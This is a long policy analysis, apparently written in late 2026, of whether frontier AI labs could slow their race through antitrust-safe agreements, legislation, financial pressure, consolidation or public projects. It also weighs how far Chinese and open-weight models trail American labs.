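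A pacing agreement falls somewhere between a safety standard and a price-fixing deal. Customers get a product that improves more slowly for the same money, though the agreement doesn't set a price or limit how many subscriptions a lab can sell. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat a contract to pause as a restriction on output and condemn it per se. Courts have sometimes used the rule of reason instead, either because an arrangement was unfamiliar or because the product couldn't exist without it, as with the common rules of a sports league. Labs could argue that a pacing agreement is unfamiliar, but the second reason wouldn't apply because AI models plainly exist without one.

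The wording of an agreement could therefore matter a great deal. Suppose labs agree to wait three months before releasing each new model. They could instead agree to release a model only after it passes certain safety tests, which usually takes three months. Both agreements cause about the same delay, but under the second, a lab that finds a faster way to make its model safe can release it sooner. The labs would still be competing, so their lawyers would have more arguments for defending the agreement under antitrust law.

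Felstead applies this reasoning to a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which labs pause when tests find that a model is dangerous. Labs face little legal risk if each decides by itself to pause, since section 1 requires an agreement, but much more if they sign a contract to pause together. They could also sign separate contracts with one auditor, who would tell them all to pause when any of their models failed, but this might amount to the same joint restriction. METR, which now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, can report on each without creating this problem, but the risk would arise if the two labs promised to stop whenever METR found a fault at the other.

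### The lawsuit of 18 September

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying customers across the country. They say that the companies illegally agreed to slow their progress and that this makes the subscriptions worth less. They are asking for three times their losses and a court order against the agreement.

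The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They also cite Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then spent several weeks working together.

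The lawsuit depends on whether the labs made an agreement with one another, because the plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to labs asking the government for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The plaintiffs also don't claim that the safety worries are fake.

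A public call to slow down is not an agreement, and neither is a rival's remark that it likes the idea. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an actual agreement. Parallel behaviour is not enough, even if each company knows what the others are doing. A lab could endorse a slower pace because it wants a law, without promising its rivals anything.

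But an agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and courts can infer one from what companies say and do. The talks Lehane mentioned could therefore matter more than the essays. If the labs discussed how to test models, they have a good defence, but if they discussed training schedules or release dates, that would be much harder to defend.

The subscribers also have to show that they lost something. This may be difficult, since Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released stronger models in October and November. Anthropic did hold something back when it later delayed training, but it didn't make the delay conditional on what rivals did. A conditional promise might have slowed the race more, but it would also have looked more like an offer to rivals.

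*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that on 3 October the case was still at the complaint stage and no judge had certified the class. Even if the suit fails, the prospect of triple damages gives labs a reason to avoid talking to one another about the pace of AI development.

### A waiver or clearer guidance

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between labs, or at least to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a law. Stan reports that the plaintiffs cite both statements, arguing that Amodei's request shows the companies knew the legal risk and that going ahead anyway shows intent.

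Altman and Amodei may both be right, because they could be talking about different things. Labs can probably share test methods and incident reports under existing law, as Altman's position implies, but a contract that limits how fast they improve their models probably needs the protection Amodei wants.

The Trump administration reacted badly. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that he was giving his personal opinion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes requests to Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption", which would go further than Amodei's public request. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss the request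 as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, which discusses how to hold safety talks without an exemption.

Antitrust experts also mostly opposed an exemption in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which collected their anonymous answers in November. The most common view was that labs don't need an exemption but would benefit from official guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a company's plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also writes that labs already have more room to cooperate than the debate implies.

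Guidance such as a business review letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs, however, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' suit. A letter may be enough to reassure labs that want to test models together, but a lab that signed a pacing agreement would still risk triple damages. One of the Chamber's experts, citing the engineers' case, also doubted that officials could legally accept less competition in exchange for safety.

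Another way would be to use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defence. The Trump administration used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Using it to slow AI development would need the support of an administration that has described the labs' request as an attempt to protect themselves from competition.

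### Laws that could bind every lab

A law would avoid most of these antitrust problems, because a lab that obeys a legal limit isn't conspiring with its rivals. By autumn 2026 Congress had several proposals, but most would require testing instead of limiting the speed of AI development.

The strongest proposal was probably a draft bill that senators were negotiating in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

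Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the Great American AI Act in June. It would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours. A bill from Ted Lieu, another Democrat, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could limit the damage from an accident without slowing the work that led to it.

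Anthropic's position shifted during the year. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But in October, Politico published a weaker bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates objected, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the provision on state laws.

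Amodei's November essay is much closer to what those advocates wanted. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out his five principles for a federal law:

- Labs assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test every frontier model, and the government can block its training or internal use as well as its release.
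- Every frontier lab admits embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors.
- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Lotz reports that Amodei now also wants states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas. Only the last two principles directly limit speed. He calls the plan an early outline.

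A regulator with the power to block models could also slow the labs, depending on how hard its tests were. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that pace themselves stay at the highest level of capability that researchers can control. A regulator that blocked every model above that level would enforce the same pace without having to set a speed. If the tests were easy, labs would lose a few weeks at most and keep racing.

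California's SB 53 and Europe's AI Act already bind the labs, but neither limits how fast they can develop AI. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which is very little for companies as large as the frontier labs. New York's governor signed a law similar to SB 53, the RAISE Act, in December 2025.

The European law requires companies to evaluate their most powerful general-purpose models, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Felstead notes that this raises safety standards for all the companies together. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue and restrict a model's sale in Europe. But these duties apply to models offered in the European market, so they are a weak check on a model that a lab uses only for its own research in California.

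| Route | Does it limit speed? | Who enforces it? | Prospects in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Only by blocking unsafe models | Federal government | Needs Republican votes and probably Trump's signature |
| Great American AI Act | No, it requires audits | Federal government | Poor, because House Democrats oppose it |
| Anthropic's October draft | Only if a court finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Federal government, through the courts | Anthropic has promised changes |
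| Amodei's five principles | Yes, through a waiting period and an industry-wide limit | Federal regulators, with licensed testers | No bill yet, and the speed limits would be the hardest part to pass |
| State laws | No | State attorneys general | California's is in force, but Congress could override it |
| EU AI Act | No | European Commission | In force |

### What the midterm elections changed

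Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, says AI will be a top priority. But most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so the Democrats will need Republican support. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need two thirds of each house to override him.

Trump would quite likely veto any strict law. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto whatever Congress enacted, and that a bipartisan deal was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, saying that Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might cooperate. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's new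 proposals had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

Mandatory testing has a better chance of becoming law than a limit on the speed of American labs. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails provided they did not leave America far behind China, and he has already backed voluntary audits in the White House Accord. Congress could also attach a testing requirement to a defence or spending bill that he wants to sign. A speed limit conflicts with his stated concern about China, so it probably won't become law in 2027 unless a serious accident changes his mind.

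### Safety rules that shut out rivals

Large companies can often afford rules that would ruin a smaller competitor. Ferguson described the labs' requests as "barriers to entry" that would protect established companies. Karpf makes a similar complaint about Anthropic, which wants the government to require testing and auditing that the company already does. He prefers former FTC chair Lina Khan's suggestion that the agency be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

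Companies have used safety as an excuse to shut out competitors before. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the national electrical code and vote to keep plastic conduit out of it. They won by four votes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the antitrust laws applied to their actions.

The race models suggest another reason for labs to want regulation. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a rule that stops every firm can leave them all better off without shutting anyone out. But the model also gives some support to limiting the number of competitors, so a lab could sincerely want a safer race and still benefit from a rule that keeps others out.

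Gan's model gives a rough idea of whether a lab has more to gain from a shared limit or from keeping rivals out. With a prize of 3*B*, each of five evenly matched labs has a stake of 1.6*B*, and each of three has a stake of 2*B*. A rule that removed two of the five would therefore raise the others' stakes by 25%, even if it did nothing for safety. For three labs that face a 75% chance of catastrophe, the shared limit more than triples the expected payoff, even after allowing for the longer wait. If that chance is only 25%, the gain is at most 28%. A lab that thinks the danger is high should care far more about the limit than about excluding rivals, while one that thinks it is low could gain about as much from either.

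Outsiders can't see what a lab's leaders believe, but they can look at whom a proposed rule would hurt. Google could easily afford a licence that costs every developer $50 million a year, but many start-ups would go out of business. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would mostly slow the leading labs and give followers time to catch up. An industry-wide limit could hurt either leaders or followers. If it required every lab to improve at the same slow rate, Anthropic, which was in front in November, would keep its lead.

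## Money, computing power and the number of labs in December 2026

Even if no law or contract slows the labs in 2027, some of them might run out of money, which could ease the race. Frontier models keep getting more expensive, and in the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI's costs were about twice its revenue. But so far the number of frontier labs has been growing.

### How many labs are near the front

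One way to measure a lab's lag is to take the score of its best model and check how long ago any lab first reached that score. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines dozens of tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores that Epoch AI had published by mid-June 2026 give these lags:

| Lab | Best model | Score | Months behind on 16 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 |
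| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 7 |
| Zhipu | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 7 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 149.7 | 10 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 10 |

Two labs were within three months of the best model, three were within six months, with Meta just outside that range, and nine were within a year. These figures are rough, partly because Epoch's margin of error puts Google's score anywhere from 152.5 to 163. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the lag also depends on which earlier model is used for comparison, because capability rises in jumps as labs release new models. Google was four months behind the first model that beat its score, but six months behind the last record-holder that scored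 lower.

Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) counted six labs with a model above 50 on the firm's own index in mid-July, up from two in early June. Zhipu, xAI, Meta and Moonshot had joined Anthropic and OpenAI. Moonshot's new Kimi K3 scored between Anthropic's best models of late May and early June, so it was less than two months behind on that index.

By early December, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were within three months of the frontier. Google's October model had beaten OpenAI's September one. Moonshot was at most about six months behind, because its July model nearly matched the best model available in early June. xAI and Meta are harder to place. Their July models only reached levels that Anthropic and OpenAI had passed before June, but Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) shows newer xAI and Meta models beating Google's best at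 knowledge work. Counting these two, about six labs were within six months of the frontier. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu were probably about a year behind or less, which would make nine labs within about a year.

The count also depends on what the tests measure. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of its tests in late October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. But Kimi led one of the revised index's nine tests, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each led at least one of the others.

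Ordinary users may barely notice the gaps between the leading labs' models. On Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, four labs were within 25 rating points of each other in March, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53% of the time.

### How long first place lasts

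OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year from March 2023, and no model has since led for more than a few months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model kept it for about seven weeks. That count probably includes times when a lab overtook its own model. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, counts 12 changes from one lab to another up to November 2026, so labs have kept the lead for less than three months on average since GPT-4 lost it. In November 2025, Google took the lead from OpenAI and lost it after 23 days.

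Artificial Analysis' ranking was more stable for much of 2026. This table uses January figures from The Decoder, April figures from Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), and later figures from Artificial Analysis (2026).

| Date | First | Next lab | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | OpenAI | Anthropic | 1 |
| April | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | (three-way tie) | 0 |
| 9 June | Anthropic | OpenAI | 5 |
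| 17 July | Anthropic | OpenAI | 1 |
| 3 September | Anthropic | OpenAI | 5 |
| 27 October | Anthropic | OpenAI | 1 |
| 28 October | Google | Anthropic | 1 |

By 17 November, Anthropic was back in first place. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI second, about two points ahead of Google.

The two indices don't always agree on the leader, so two labs can both have reason to think they are losing. In early September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put OpenAI's new model five points behind Anthropic's. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it was two points ahead on Epoch's index.

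Labs that fell behind have also stayed in the race. Google shared first place in April but was not among the six labs scoring above 50 in July. It went more than seven months without releasing a new model above its smaller Flash class. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) then ranked it in the top three again in September, and a month later it was first. Meta also returned to the leading group after a poor 2025. xAI became part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, but the merger didn't reduce the number of labs because SpaceX had no frontier lab of its own.

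### What could push labs out

Companies are spending more on data centres every quarter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the largest cloud companies' capital spending was $156 billion in the first three months of 2026, and projected $770 billion for the year and over $1 trillion for 2027. A lab without a rich owner has to rent capacity in those data centres or persuade investors to pay for new ones.

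OpenAI is the biggest lab in that position. The Next Web reported that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The Wall Street Journal reported that its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If it used up cash at the rate of its third-quarter loss, the $30 billion it was seeking from investors in September would last about eight months.

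Labs also have little time to earn back what they spend on a model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November, matched the company's September flagship on Artificial Analysis' index at about 15% of the cost per task. In July, the price of performance just below the frontier fell by half to two thirds in eight days. Google launched both of its main autumn models at half price.

Investors became more nervous during the autumn. The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, and an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. When share prices fall, a listed company has to sell more new shares to raise the same amount of money, and private investors may offer less too. But Anthropic's shares began trading two weeks after the Nasdaq's fall, so it was still possible to raise money by selling shares to the public.

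Power and chips also limit the labs. The largest AI data centre operating in September, xAI's Colossus 2, could draw an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Huxiu reported that Google had no public date for giving consumers its best October model and was working on a version cheap enough to offer to a billion users. If even Google has to ration its best model, a new company would struggle to match it.

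### What keeps labs in

Google, Meta and Alibaba fund their labs from their other businesses, but this money has limits too. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $51.4 billion on capital investments in the third quarter, and its free cash flow (the cash left after such investments) was minus $9.1 billion. Free cash flow was negative for the second quarter in a row, and the shares fell by more than 10% in after-hours trading. Alphabet could have closed the gap by cutting its investments by 18%, whereas OpenAI would have had to halve its costs to break even.

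Long contracts make it hard for an independent lab to cut back. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for computing, though it could still change some of those plans. Once a lab has signed a firm contract for a data centre, it pays whether or not it trains anything there, so a pause would save little money and the lab would need more revenue to cover the bill.

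Investors also reward speed. Martin notes that AI shares fell in the week that the labs' leaders called for a slower pace, and cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027. Axios estimated that about 40% of the stock market depended on expectations about AI. A listed lab that slowed down could therefore expect its shareholders to object, and a government that made every lab slow down would risk a wider fall in share prices.

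Epoch AI estimated in October that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold in a year, but it still allows several labs to expand at once.

Following is also much cheaper than leading. DeepSeek's V3.2 came out less than five months after xAI's Grok 4 and scored within half a point of it, but by Epoch AI's estimates it took less than a hundredth of the computation to train. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and neither figure includes earlier experiments, but the gap is so large that the conclusion would hold even if the estimates were well off. A lab that can't afford to lead can therefore stay a few months behind and still take customers from the leaders.

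A shortage of money would probably first reduce the number of labs at the very front. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would reduce the danger by widening the gap between the leader and the runner-up. But Google's return to the front shows that the gap can close again within months.

### What a lab short of money does

A lab that runs low on money might buy fewer chips and do less research, or it might rush. Economists call the second response gambling for resurrection. Suppose a lab owes its lenders $20 billion. If it develops its next model carefully, the company will be worth $15 billion, all of which goes to the lenders. If it rushes, it has a 30% chance of being worth $40 billion and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. Rushing is worse on average, at $12 billion, even without counting the danger to the public. But shareholders can expect $6 billion from rushing and nothing from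 being careful, so they prefer to rush.

A lab funded mainly by selling shares has less reason to take risks with lenders' money. But if it has to raise more money every few months, it needs something impressive to show investors each time.

Cutting safety research would not save much. Globaia reports that Anthropic used 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of July, not counting work that helped capabilities just as much. Shortening testing is more tempting, because it lets a lab start selling sooner. If a new model would add 10% to revenue of $50 billion a year, releasing it a month early would bring in about $0.4 billion, which is small compared with OpenAI's quarterly loss. A lab would have a stronger reason to skip that month of testing if it feared that customers would leave for good or that investors would stop funding it.

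Google showed some signs of hurry in the autumn. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon about three hours before Alphabet reported its poor cash flow, and only two weeks after opening the previous model to paying users. It released another model, Gemini 4 Neon, three weeks later. This looks like an attempt to impress investors, but the timing could be a coincidence. Google also gave Carbon to selected users first, including cybersecurity organisations, so it may have rushed the announcement without rushing the safety work.

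OpenAI took the cautious option when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though its revenue was flat. It did have a financial reason to be careful, because it risked being sued over another accident.

There is less evidence that a shortage of money has slowed any lab down. Alphabet kept investing through two quarters of negative cash flow, and Anthropic delayed its next model just after its shares began trading, when it was presumably well funded. Labs with plenty of money may find it easier to hold back. If so, a financial crisis could reduce the number of labs but make the remaining ones less willing to slow down.

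### Whether a small lead grows

Labs gain less from being first if their rivals soon catch up, and more if recursive self-improvement lets the leader pull further ahead.

A lab's lead can grow in capability while staying the same length in time. According to Globaia, METR found that Anthropic's scores on a version of Epoch's index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. If a rival speeds up just as much and stays three months behind, the gap still grows from almost 4 points to more than 7. If only the leader speeds up, the lead grows in time as well, because a lab working at double speed does two years of research while its rival does one.

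Copying reduces the reward for being ahead. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If rivals can always catch up in four months, the leader has only that long to profit from each advance. A four-month lead may still be very valuable if AI is improving fast enough, especially if the leader could use the time to do something its rivals can't undo.

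METR's November assessment is the best evidence that the process has begun. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase, mainly by helping human researchers. AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The estimate falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other labs' models. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster, which suggests it thinks they could copy what it has learned.

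Google's experience, however, suggests that a lab with enough money and chips can catch up with one whose research has apparently been sped up by AI. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up and said that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed its strong September model to more compute and better-funded teams. That same month, it overtook Anthropic on Artificial Analysis' index. Google DeepMind's chief later gave AI more of the credit, which weakens the comparison.

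Anthropic then moved ahead again. The best score on Epoch's index rose 8 points, from 166 in early September to 174 in November, while the previous 8 points had taken about six months. Globaia notes that this could be a single jump or the start of faster progress. If Anthropic keeps moving at twice its old pace, it will make two years' worth of progress in 2027. If each improvement speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model gives four to five years' worth.

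An earlier acceleration did not leave one lab permanently ahead. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time labs turned to models that reason at length before answering. Several labs learned to build such models, and the lead kept changing. The same could happen with AI-led research, but a private model that keeps improving a lab's next one may be harder for rivals to copy than a method.

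So far the evidence suggests that rivals catch up quickly, but a belief that leads will soon start to compound could intensify the race even if it is wrong. A lab that holds this belief has a reason to accept heavy losses in 2027 and cut its testing short, because it expects a place at the front to be worth far more once leads compound than it is now.

### Mergers and public projects

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include consolidation and a cautious public project among the policies that can reduce the danger in some circumstances. How much a merger would help depends on which labs merge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if enmity is 0.5 and three labs have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the leader's safety level is only 0.2 because the second lab is so close. If the first two merge, the lead grows to at least 0.4 and the safety level to at least 0.8. A merger between followers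 can reduce both the lead and the safety level, because it may create a lab strong enough to threaten the leader.

The safest merger in this model is therefore the one that would concentrate power the most, and competition authorities would probably oppose it. Under guidelines from 2023, American regulators measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the results. Five labs with equal shares would score 2,000, and a merger between two of them would raise the score to 2,800. Regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the score by more than 100 to a total above 1,800.

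A financial crisis could make some mergers between labs possible, because courts can allow a company to buy a failing rival if no other available buyer would harm competition less. A lab close to bankruptcy might therefore be able to merge with Google when a healthy one could not. The buyer would still have the lab's chips and researchers. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a smaller number of owners would put more of these resources into safety. But if the buyer used them to develop AI faster, the leading lab would speed up even though there were fewer labs.

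The main objection to consolidation is that a single company could end up in control of AI, the same concern that led to OpenAI's founding. People who want to seize power have usually needed many others to cooperate, including officials and soldiers who can refuse. A company whose AI could do most of these people's work would need far fewer of them. Separate labs also test each other's models and give customers alternatives. If everyone relied on one model, a hidden flaw in it would affect everyone at once.

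A public lab could compete with the private ones or replace them. One that competed would leave power divided, but it would be expensive. OpenAI's costs in the third quarter ran at an annual rate of about $84 billion, more than three times NASA's budget. A public lab with few customers to serve would need less money, but it would still have to compete with private labs for chips and researchers.

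A single national project would end the race inside one country, but whoever ran the government would control what the project built. It would not necessarily be cautious, either. The American atomic bomb project, for example, continued after Germany surrendered.

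## China and open-weight models as a reason to keep racing

A rule that slowed every American lab would not bind Chinese labs, so some people worry that a slowdown would give the lead to an authoritarian government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this worry in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, that China was still in the race, and that the free world's survival was therefore at stake.

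The argument depends on four claims:

- Chinese labs are close enough to take the lead during a slowdown.
- They would keep going if American labs slowed down.
- They could keep up their speed without better American models to learn from.
- Being first is worth the extra danger of racing.

### How far behind Chinese labs are

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag behind closed models is a reasonable indication of how far China trails. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as each open-weight model to the day that model's weights became public. He used an Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time.

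| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, or about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind.

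Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, and that every model at the frontier in that time was American. Estimates can differ widely even for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis' main index, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 2.2 months behind. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the same model in April and put it about eight months behind.

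The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public tests may understate the lag. The lag also varies by skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

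Opinion swung in the second half of 2026. Kimi K3's release in July prompted Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), noted that no Chinese model was in the top ten on Artificial Analysis' main index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12th, with 47 points to the leader's 65. It had ranked fourth before Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October, but Qi thinks the new tests are fairer because they include more real software engineering and scientific research.

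A lag of three to nine months fits most of this evidence. The lower figure comes from Raschka's index, and the higher one is closer to the results on harder or private tests. All these figures compare released models, and labs in either country may have better unreleased ones.

### What Chinese labs learn from American ones

*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that the question should be how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. The answer depends on how much of China's progress comes from its own chips, researchers and data, and how much comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage or imitation of American models.

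The main form of imitation is distillation, training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes an example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to improve an Alibaba model. Developers can thus reuse an expensive answer from a leading model many times. Qi thinks the most valuable material for training models that work as agents is a record of how a strong model tackles a problem, fails and tries again.

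Anthropic said in February that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Qi notes that the companies have not publicly confirmed all the details. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

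There is better evidence from after American labs made distillation harder, though it rests on anonymous sources. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Zhipu missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation. Zhipu did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, so losing some access to American models' answers had not stopped its work.

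Distillation helps a lab catch up with a leader more than overtake it, because the leading model's answers contain little about how to surpass it. If American labs stopped improving their models, Chinese labs could keep learning from the existing ones for a while, but would then depend more on their own research. This weakens the claim that Chinese labs would continue at full speed. But they also have original ideas, and American labs have learned from DeepSeek's work on efficiency. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models.

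### How long American labs could wait

Suppose American labs are nine months ahead and stop improving their models for six months. What remains of the lead depends on the followers.

| What Chinese labs do during the delay | Their progress | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Continue at full speed | 6 months | 3 months |
| Slow to half speed, for lack of better models to imitate | 3 months | 6 months |
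| Stop as well | None | 9 months |

If American labs stopped, the followers would catch up in nine months at full speed, or 18 months at half speed. If American labs instead halved their speed and the followers didn't slow down, the gap would shrink by half a month each month and close after 18 months. If both sides halved their speed, the gap would never close.

But if the lead is only three months, as measured by Raschka's index, a six-month stop would put China three months ahead if its labs continued at full speed. If they slowed to half speed, the two countries would be level. The outcome therefore depends as much on the size of the lead as on how China would respond. Either way, the objection applies to a long delay across the whole American industry. When Anthropic alone waits six weeks, OpenAI and Google are still ahead of China.

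Open-weight models limit what a delay can achieve against misuse. If a Chinese lab is on course to publish a model next June that can help with cyberattacks, an American pause may not change that date. It could even leave defenders worse off, because they would have less time to find and fix weaknesses with a stronger American model. A pause is more useful against the danger that a lab loses control of its most advanced AI, since that AI would be less advanced. Gan's result that labs would stop racing if they all published their findings at once doesn't help here, because the American labs keep theirs private.

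American policy can also lengthen the lead. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad. If each new model still came out 64 days behind, the lag just before the next release would rise from about eight months to 14, assuming no other Chinese lab released a better model in between. American labs could use the extra months for safety work, though nothing requires them to.

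### Would China slow down too?

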